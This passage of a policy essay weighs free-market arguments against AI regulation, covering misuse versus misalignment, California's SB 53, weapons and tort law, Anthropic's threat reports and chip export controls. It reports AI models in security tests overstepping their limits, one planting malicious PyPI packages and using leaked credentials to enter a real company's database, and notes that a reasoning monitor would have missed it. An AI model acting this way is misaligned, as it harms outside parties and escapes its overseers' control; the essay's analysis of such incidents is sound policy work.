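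Past failed predictions of human extinction are weak evidence against new ones, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Hyden's better argument is about how to respond to the risk. He fears that a ban on advanced AI would hand the lead to China, and he wants companies to regulate themselves. As evidence that they can, he mentions that Anthropic caught foreign adversaries trying to use its technology to build weapons.

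That is encouraging, but Anthropic's record also shows the limits of self-regulation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier.

Hyden also quotes President Trump, who said of AI, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing a hoax. Yet Trump's AI Action Plan treats biosecurity as a problem to prepare for, and his administration has since made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding.

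In Reason, Matthew Petti argues that the fear of superintelligence is making AI less safe. He thinks it pushes governments and companies to keep the technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly, and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of tools to defend against harmful uses. He also questions the assumptions behind the fear, such as that an AI could become smarter than people while remaining fixed on an arbitrary, destructive goal.

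Petti's argument about defence works well for computer security, where the person who finds a flaw can often fix it. It works less well for biology, because knowing how to make a virus more contagious doesn't give anyone a vaccine.

### Buterin's larger exception

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the clearest counterexample to the reputation. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) praises technology in general and argues that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. But he makes an exception for AI itself because he sees it as a new kind of mind that, unlike any earlier invention, could overtake human intelligence and displace people as the dominant species.

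He calls his position "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow an epidemic whether it came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI.

*d/acc: one year later* (2025) considers what to do if defence isn't enough. It proposes starting with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, the essay would have governments able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so officials could not shut down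 one company's machines and leave a rival's running.

This power is far more drastic than anything Ball or Thierer would accept, and it would need the kind of international cooperation that Thierer thinks governments can't sustain. But Buterin's answer to the fear of tyranny is ingenious. Because the power is all-or-nothing, it is hard to use for favouritism, and it would not require anyone to inspect what people do with their own computers.

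The table compares these positions with those of Thierer, Crawford and the signers of the June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA. "Silent" means that the person or letter did not address the question.

| | Misuse for weapons or attacks | Loss of control | Rule accepted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Real for cyberattacks, and probably soon for biology | Unlikely, not impossible | Biosecurity rules, SB 53, private oversight bodies |
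| Marc Andreessen | Real | A "category error" | No new one until someone identifies a new harmful use |
| Marc Hyden | Real, but companies catch it | Doubtful | Voluntary measures only |
| Matthew Petti | Real, and the public needs tools for defence | Rests on doubtful assumptions | Opposes a ban on uncontrolled research |
| Trump administration | Real for biology | A "hoax", according to Trump | DNA screening for federal grantees |
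| Adam Thierer | Real for autonomous weapons | Not a reason to ban AI | Some precaution for autonomous weapons |
| Signatories of the DNA letter | AI may make biological weapons easier to build | Silent | Mandatory DNA screening |
| Jason Crawford | Engineered pandemics could be worse than nuclear war | So could rogue AI | Narrow limits on pathogen research; silent on AI |
| Vitalik Buterin | Real | Real, and unique to AI | Liability, then a worldwide cut in computing power |

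Ball and the Trump administration best fit the reputation for making exceptions for misuse but not misalignment. Andreessen and Hyden accept the danger of misuse but no binding new rule against it. Thierer fits the reputation less neatly than he appears to, because his one firm exception for AI covers weapons that select their own targets. Such a weapon can hit the wrong targets without anyone intending it, so his exception already covers a machine that acts outside human control.

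### Reasons for the difference

Misuse has a culprit, whereas there may be nobody to punish when a model does damage by itself. Advocates who treat misuse as the more serious hazard can point to this difference, but harm is harder to correct afterwards without a culprit, which strengthens the case for acting in advance. Even when there is a culprit, liability may be little use. Ball mocked the idea that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic is an adequate answer, saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. Suing the developer has limits too because, as Shavell argued, a defendant may be unable to pay for all the harm. In his essay, Ball imagines a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with a model from Anthropic, which he says is worth $800 billion. He has misuse in mind, but the shortfall would be just as large if the model attacked without instructions.

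Another reason is that governments can stop some misuse at physical control points. A terrorist needs DNA, a laboratory or uranium, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. But a rogue AI would also need DNA and a laboratory to start an epidemic, so whether a control point exists depends on the means of attack, not on who intends it. DNA screening helps against both criminals and rogue AIs, but not if they attack entirely over computer networks.

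Misalignment is also more speculative. Ball told 80,000 Hours that governments should normally react to problems, but he made an exception for quantum computers, which could break the codes that protect today's communications. Mathematicians know how the attack would work and have designed new codes to resist it, so governments can prepare. By contrast, nobody knows what form the most capable AI will take. If future models learn continuously from everything they do, they will need different rules from models that can read longer documents. Ball fears that a law written too early would lock in the wrong rules.

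This is a strong argument against detailed rules for imagined systems. It is weaker against rules that require companies to look for warning signs and report them, because those rules would supply the missing knowledge. Catastrophic misuse is speculative too, since nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic, but there is evidence of smaller attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. By September there was also evidence of models doing harm that nobody had asked for.

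Finally, companies already want products they can control. A bank won't buy an agent that might empty its accounts, and one reader of Ball's essay argued that investors will offer cheaper capital to developers with a good safety record. This pressure is strongest where customers can see the fault and bear the damage, and weaker when a model harms strangers or misbehaves only in rare conditions. Hyden himself reports that some AI executives have asked for more regulation, which suggests that they don't think the market is enough. Andreessen would suspect their motives, because he thinks large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. He may be right about some of them, but a rule can still be necessary when the companies asking for it are self-interested.

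### Models that attacked real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis.

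In each test, a model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The safeguards that ship with Anthropic's public models were off, as is usual in such tests.

In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their tools. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number but could not get any, so it found a free disposable email service instead. It then published three versions of its package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

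The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its behaviour, researchers restarted it from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it judged them to be misalignment, consisting of biased reasoning and recklessness.

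Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

These incidents answer part of Andreessen's argument by showing that a model can pursue a task for many hours, work around obstacles and harm people whom nobody meant it to harm, whether or not it can want anything. They also weaken Ball's assurance that people can limit what an agent knows, since people must set those limits correctly. But the models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what they had done, and people had told them to attack something. The incidents are therefore good evidence that misalignment can do real damage, but very little evidence that an AI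 would set out to destroy humanity.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking a network. A better comparison is a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The cyber safeguards were off in that test too, so an ordinary customer would be much less likely to see this.

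Results from the newer models give Ball some support. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is progress on alignment, but 30 per cent is still high. It is more troubling that the company's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would also have missed the PyPI incident, because it reads the model's reasoning and, on that basis, classified the events as not real.

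### METR's review

The incidents were small, so judging the risk of catastrophe takes a longer argument. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

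METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

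Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An advocate of light regulation can fairly quote the review as evidence that no catastrophe was imminent in the summer of 2026. It is much less reassuring about later models, because a risk kept low by limited capabilities will rise as capabilities improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar verdict on AI that speeds up AI research. It judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

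The review also weakens Ball's first reason for doubting existential risk. He told Beyer that progress on alignment was reassuring, but what reassured the reviewers was mainly what the models could not yet do.

### How SB 53 defines catastrophe

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, covers both misuse and misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list it among recent legal frameworks that address loss of control.

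The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
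- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons provision clearly describes misuse. A model could meet either of the other two without anyone intending harm. The definition also doesn't depend on whether AI can have desires, so Andreessen's objection that a machine isn't alive wouldn't affect it.

The duties are light. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, and must report serious incidents to the state. They don't need permission to release a model. This may explain how Ball could support the law while doubting that models will go rogue, since someone who thinks a danger is unlikely can still want companies to look for it if doing so takes little effort.

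But the thresholds leave out most early warnings. Mythos 5's attack through PyPI injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The law therefore probably did not require the company to report the attack.

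## Does existing criminal and weapons law already cover catastrophic misuse of AI?

Opponents of laws such as SB 53 often argue that the worst things a person could do with AI are already crimes. In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen pointed out that hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, creating a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are all illegal, and said he knew of no proposed misuse of AI that was legal.

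Existing law largely covers the people who would use AI to commit these crimes. Federal law punishes anyone who makes a biological weapon, whatever tools they use, even if the weapon hasn't hurt anyone. But it rarely applies to the company whose model they used, unless someone there knew about the plan.

### The argument from existing law

Matt Perault, who leads a16z's work on AI policy, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but no special regime dictates how manufacturers make hammers. Perault adds in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that Congress put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and instead held people responsible for how they used them. He would give prosecutors more money and technical training rather than impose new rules on developers.

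a16z's fullest statement on who should pay for harm is *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. It calls regulating development a "bank shot", because making toolmakers assess the risk of fraud is a roundabout way to stop fraudsters. Under its proposal, courts would presume users liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the developer had designed the product to do wrong. The firm was still making the general case in July 2026, when Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed in *Steven Sinofsky* whether existing laws already deal with many of the risks people attribute to AI.

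The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, takes a similar position. Its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) recommended after-the-fact enforcement aimed at concrete harms for both open and closed models. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026), the institute's head of AI policy, would keep general tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. He objects to states creating new duties for developers because he thinks this would shift enforcement from wrongdoers to whoever has the most money.

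Thierer, of the R Street Institute, agrees that existing law can cover most uses of AI, but he no longer leaves frontier models to the criminal law. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that states could use general laws to police harmful uses after they occur, while the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety and security of frontier models. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, published in Out of Control in June 2026, he and Chilson still opposed licensing but asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety."

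Andreessen's firm, a16z, has also shifted its position slightly. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or evade human control. It also recommends that the Justice Department look for gaps in existing law, which is worth doing only if Andreessen could have been wrong about that law in 2023.

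### What the statutes forbid

These are the main federal offences, all in Title 18 of the US Code. Each can apply to a company as well as a person.

| Statute | Who commits the offence | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (section 175) | Anyone who develops, acquires or possesses a germ or toxin for use as a weapon, or helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that isn't peaceful |
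| Chemical weapons (229) | Anyone who makes, acquires, possesses or uses one, or helps someone else to | Knowledge; a toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends a permitted use, such as research |
| Nuclear materials (831) | Among others, anyone who handles them without authority when this causes, or is likely to cause, death, injury or serious damage | Intent to handle the material; if the charge is causing harm, knowledge of that too |
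| Weapons of mass destruction (2332a) | Anyone who uses one without authority, or threatens, attempts or conspires to | In practice, knowing use; an attempt or conspiracy requires intent |
| Weapons instruction (842(p)) | Anyone who teaches or distributes information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans one |
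| Material support (2339A) | Anyone who provides money, training, expert advice or other help for listed crimes, including the first four here | Knowledge or intent that the help will go towards such a crime |
| Computer fraud (1030) | Anyone who breaks into a computer or damages it with malicious code | Usually intent to enter without permission or to cause damage; recklessness is enough for some offences |

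The legal definitions of these weapons are broad. In section 2332a, a "weapon of mass destruction" includes a grenade and the bazooka in Thierer's example. Prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against a woman who had spread irritants on a rival's door handle and letterbox, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law did not cover her conduct.

Much of this law also applies before any harm occurs. Congress banned the development and possession of biological weapons in 1989. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who held dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who knowingly keeps a germ of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies now faces up to ten years in prison. Laboratories must register to hold certain pathogens, and private buyers need a permit for most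 explosives.

Anyone who cites these laws as a reason not to regulate AI in advance is therefore citing laws that apply before any harm occurs. The guide from a16z compares rules on AI development to *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. But a person who keeps anthrax spores in his garage is guilty even if he would never have used them. Congress banned possession because waiting until someone used the germs would have been too dangerous.

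Advocates of permissionless innovation can still object to licensing every AI model, because far more people want AI models than want the materials that existing weapons law controls. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only the few models that can give expert help with a weapon.

The offences of instruction and material support seem the most likely to apply to a developer, because Congress wrote them for people who help others commit crimes. But both depend on what the helper knew or intended. A company normally knows something through its employees, and a model can answer a user without any employee knowing about it.

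Courts have held publishers responsible in extreme cases. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* (Willems, 2026) discusses *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, in which a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of a manual for hired killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers and that its book had helped with the killings. A company that deliberately sold personal coaching in crime might also be liable, but no ordinary AI developer would make such a concession.

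### One plot from beginning to end

Suppose that a man with some training in biology decides to start an epidemic, and that he works alone.

A would-be attacker rarely commits a crime by asking a model for advice, because an attempt requires a substantial step towards the offence, and a few questions would probably count only as preparation. If he had asked a friend and the friend had agreed to help, both could be guilty of conspiracy, but he can't conspire with a model because it isn't a person. Only the developer could notice his questions, if it monitored conversations, and nobody could if he ran an open model on his own computer. The developer has broken none of these laws unless an employee learns of the attacker's purpose and lets the help continue. Federal law requires online services to report any child abuse images they discover, but imposes no comparable general duty to report weapons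 plots.

Next he acquires materials. Buying ordinary laboratory equipment is legal, although a prosecutor who could prove his purpose might call it a substantial step towards the offence. A supplier might catch him if it screens DNA orders or checks its customers. Once he has a dangerous agent and intends to use it as a weapon, he has committed the full offence under section 175 and faces up to life in prison, but the developer's legal position hasn't changed.

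Preparing the weapon is a crime under the same section, but this stage may be the hardest to detect because the attacker can work in private. Police would probably need a tip from a neighbour or relative. If the attacker asks the model for help whenever something fails, the developer may have more evidence of the plot than anyone else. But the developer commits no crime without knowledge of the plot, and nobody can sue it for an injury that hasn't happened yet.

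Finally he attacks, which is a crime under section 2332a and murder if anyone dies. The authorities will find out, but perhaps not quickly, because infected people take time to fall ill. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Victims can now sue the developer, but prosecutors still can't convict it of helping him unless they show that somebody there knew.

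The law gives police good grounds to arrest this man well before he attacks, but the company most likely to have the evidence has no duty to look for it. Looking even creates a small legal risk for the company, because an employee who reads a flagged conversation and fails to act may have the knowledge that the statutes require. Deliberately avoiding the truth is no defence, but failing to build a monitoring system may not count as deliberate avoidance.

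As a partial solution, the a16z guide proposes that developers should not face greater liability for anticipating harmful uses, and that those that promptly report failures of their models to the government should get legal protection for what they submit. This would reduce the legal risk of looking for such problems, but companies could still choose not to look.

### Deterrence and detection

The 2001 anthrax letters weaken the case for relying on punishment to prevent misuse. The risk of life imprisonment under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 did not deter whoever sent them, and five people died. After one of the largest investigations in its history, the FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, as the culprit. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the evidence against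 him.

Catching the culprit after a first attack may also take too long to prevent a second. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. The police had not stopped the cult by the following March, when it attacked the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

Advocates of permissionless innovation can fairly point out that catastrophic attacks are very rare. Fear of prison is surely part of the reason, especially for criminals who want to enjoy their money. But another reason is that most people don't know how to make a weapon capable of such an attack. AI could change that, and the law would deter people no more than it does now.

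Suppose that 1,000 people in a country can make a biological weapon, that one person in 10,000 would like to use one, and that fear of prison stops 99 per cent of those. The expected number of attackers is

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.001

If AI raised the number of capable people from a thousand to a million, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.001 to one. The law would deter the same share of people as before, but the danger would be a thousand times greater. These figures are invented, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign in their trial that models from 2025 had such an effect. Still, a law that was good enough when few people had the skills may become inadequate as more people gain them.

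Using an AI model can also make a plotter harder to catch. Police stop some plots because the plotter approaches an informant while looking for a partner. Someone who gets advice from a model has one less reason to talk to anyone, although a developer that monitors its service could detect the plot and report it.

### Suing the developer

If the criminal law seldom reaches developers, the fear of lawsuits might make them careful. Negligence is the most obvious claim. A victim has to show that the developer owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused his injury. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is careless when

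*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by 1 in 10,000. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that doesn't use it is negligent under Hand's formula. In theory, existing negligence law already requires the kind of precaution a regulator would.

A victim who sued the developer would face several obstacles. Judges are reluctant to hold a defendant responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer that had published its own warnings about bioweapons would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, but the victim would still have to prove that the attacker would have failed without the model, which could be impossible if nobody had kept the conversations. Most courts also refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, so a restaurant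 that closed during the epidemic would probably get nothing. Shavell's model also implies that the threat of a trillion-dollar judgment does little to deter a company worth far less.

Under product liability law, a victim can argue that the design itself was defective. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but that was a pretrial ruling about an app. In some places, as a16z notes, the victim must also show that a safer design was economically feasible. Anthropic's biology filters suggest that such a design is feasible for a model on a company's own servers. A safer design is harder to identify for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

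Advocates want limits on these lawsuits. The guide warns that pending cases could bring massive punishments for general-purpose tools, and proposes that lawmakers consider capping damages, setting a deadline for suing over old products, and making each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Under that last rule, if a jury put 95 per cent of the blame for $10 billion of harm on a terrorist and 5 per cent on the developer, the developer would owe $500 million, and the victims would have to seek the other $9.5 billion from the terrorist.

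Such limits may be sensible for ordinary harms, and the guide allows for special treatment where many lives or society as a whole are at risk. But the firm can't easily argue both that existing law makes developers careful enough and that lawmakers should weaken that law.

Economists often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The International Center for Law & Economics, a market-oriented research centre, invokes this principle against broad liability for developers, who have limited control over what others do with their models. The principle works well when everyone involved would rather avoid the harm. A terrorist could avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking, but he wants to cause it, so only the developer is likely to respond to the prospect of a lawsuit.

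*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would get protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse. This would replace an uncertain penalty after a disaster with some scrutiny before it. Companies would accept only if they feared being sued, so Ball evidently thinks they have reason to.

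*Radical Optionality* argues that market incentives are probably not enough, because competition pushes companies to move quickly and spend too little on safety, and because markets handle large harms to outsiders poorly. Companies do have reasons besides lawsuits to be careful, such as their reputations and the consciences of their staff. How careful those reasons make them is partly an empirical question, and by late 2026 one developer had published a good deal of evidence about itself.

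### Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's September threat report describes six cases of work on conventional weapons and five of biological research that could support a weapon. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is.

Of the six conventional cases, three involved users in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, and was also developing a ballistic missile that it hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In one of the Russian cases, freelancers were building a drone swarm whose software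 could select targets, including people, and trigger an explosion without a human decision.

The biology cases are more ambiguous. In May 2026 a filter blocked a grant application for research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the application to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then used Claude to write much of the code that sent the platform's sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

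Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The filters limited that work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can be medicines as well as poisons.

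Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. If the research was genuine, section 175 would not make it a crime even in the United States. The rocket builders were plainly making weapons, but an American prosecutor has little hope of getting anyone arrested in northern Yemen. In these cases, the company's own rules served the purpose that Andreessen assigns to criminal law.

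Anthropic searched for misuse, closed accounts and shared what it learned with governments and other companies, which gives advocates of permissionless innovation some encouragement. But it did so voluntarily, and it says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible bioweapons misuse on its platform. The chikungunya case also shows that one careful company can do little when a customer can take a refused question to a more permissive model.

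### What a new duty would cost

Advocates predict that new duties on developers would mostly hurt lawful users. According to the a16z guide, a developer that had to reduce the risk of illegal output nearly to zero might refuse whole subjects, give only generic answers or make people fill in structured prompts. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, complain that politicians were proposing greatly expanded liability for harms that had not yet happened. Advocates also argue that start-ups would suffer most because they can't afford teams of lawyers, and that a determined attacker would use a foreign or open model.

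The threat report supports part of this. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also concluded that a filter can't reliably detect a user's intent in highly technical fields, so it can't allow all the good uses while preventing the bad ones. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, which is useful for making vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. A developer that faced ruin for any dangerous answer would refuse to help with either use.

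Anthropic prefers to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers. Most users never ask about viruses and would be unaffected, but vetting would be hard on a capable scientist without a well-known institution. Vetting is also a kind of permission, which should at least make advocates of permissionless innovation uncomfortable.

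The objection about burden is therefore strong against a law that makes developers answer for everything their users do, but much weaker against a duty on the largest developers to test for weapons-related abilities, watch for serious misuse and report a credible plot. That duty would apply at the first stage of the hypothetical, where current law helps least. The FBI might then visit the man who wanted to start an epidemic before he had acquired anything, though he could still escape notice by using an open model.

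Monitoring would reduce privacy. Some business customers use Claude under agreements that the company will not keep their data, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. A duty to watch for plots would require storing some conversations that honest customers want deleted. Libertarians have good reason to worry about who else might read these conversations, so a law would need to limit how long companies keep records and what they may report.

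a16z and Thierer both accept a federal role in testing or overseeing frontier models, but neither has accepted that developers should have to look for plots among their own users.

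## Why do some opponents of AI regulation support export controls on AI chips?

Some people who oppose licences for AI models support strict export licences for the chips that run them. They usually argue that export controls hold back China, a military rival, while leaving Americans free to build what they like. Few of them mention catastrophic risk, so their support for export controls doesn't show that they would accept regulation of dangerous AI at home.

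### How the licences work

Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some lower-scoring ones. Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, scores about 15,800. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's, which a Taiwanese company manufactures.

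An applicant for an export licence tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will receive the chips and how they will be used. The State, Defense and Energy departments can comment, and BIS then approves the application, refuses it or adds conditions. When a Chinese company wants the most powerful chips, officials start with a presumption of refusal. Anyone who wilfully ships chips without a required licence risks up to twenty years in prison.

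Export controls are a clear example of prior permission, because the seller has to ask the government before selling. The government doesn't have to show that a particular buyer would do harm, and a slow answer has the same effect as a refusal. The rules have also changed often.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration requires licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them |
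| October 2023 | BIS adds the modified chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights |
| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, and then allows them again; it also announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
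| January 2026 | BIS opens a route for selling China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20 |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, the January 2026 policy effectively charges a 25 per cent fee and caps sales to China at half of each chip's American sales. That would allow almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalents, which IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* puts at about two years of Chinese production. In the same month, members of Congress were pushing to restrict China's remote access to such chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these mixed signals about what the United States was trying to accomplish. The fee should bother a libertarian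 most of all, because a government shouldn't sell exceptions to controls on dangerous chips or restrict sales of chips that aren't dangerous.

The November rule closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips they couldn't import, for example in a Malaysian data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance (roughly 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the customer is American. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the bureau grants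 the licences but did not decide this policy.

### Supporters and opponents

The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes the most detailed case for strict controls. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times China's share of the AI computing power produced in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales could reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. IFP lists three benefits of a large lead, all of which concern winning a competition rather than preventing a disaster: American companies can train better models, more of them can compete, and they can run more AI agents.

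Writers at the American Enterprise Institute also support export controls. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants America to export computing power to the world, "just not to China". A month later, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) complained that Washington was protecting loopholes that China could exploit. Conservative magazines have supported the controls too. In *Nvidia*, published in National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the November rule as overdue, and City Journal has called for keeping the limits on chips and enforcing them more strictly.

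Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, has supported strict export controls. The 2025 AI Action Plan, which his colleague Dean Ball helped write, recommends tougher enforcement and checks on where chips are. But the plan states the administration's policy, so it is only weak evidence of Ball's own view. Ball told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be the most dovish president on China for quite some time.

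David Sacks is the best-known opponent of the export controls. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned for the sale of H200 chips to China. They argue that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them, but will build its own if it can't. Sacks also suspects the motives of the controls' supporters. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, reports that when Huang briefly lost his job in November, Sacks framed it as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

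The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, argued in 2025 that export controls on AI chips had helped Huawei and reduced American companies' sales. Cato's scholars, who favour free trade, have generally wanted to keep such controls narrow.

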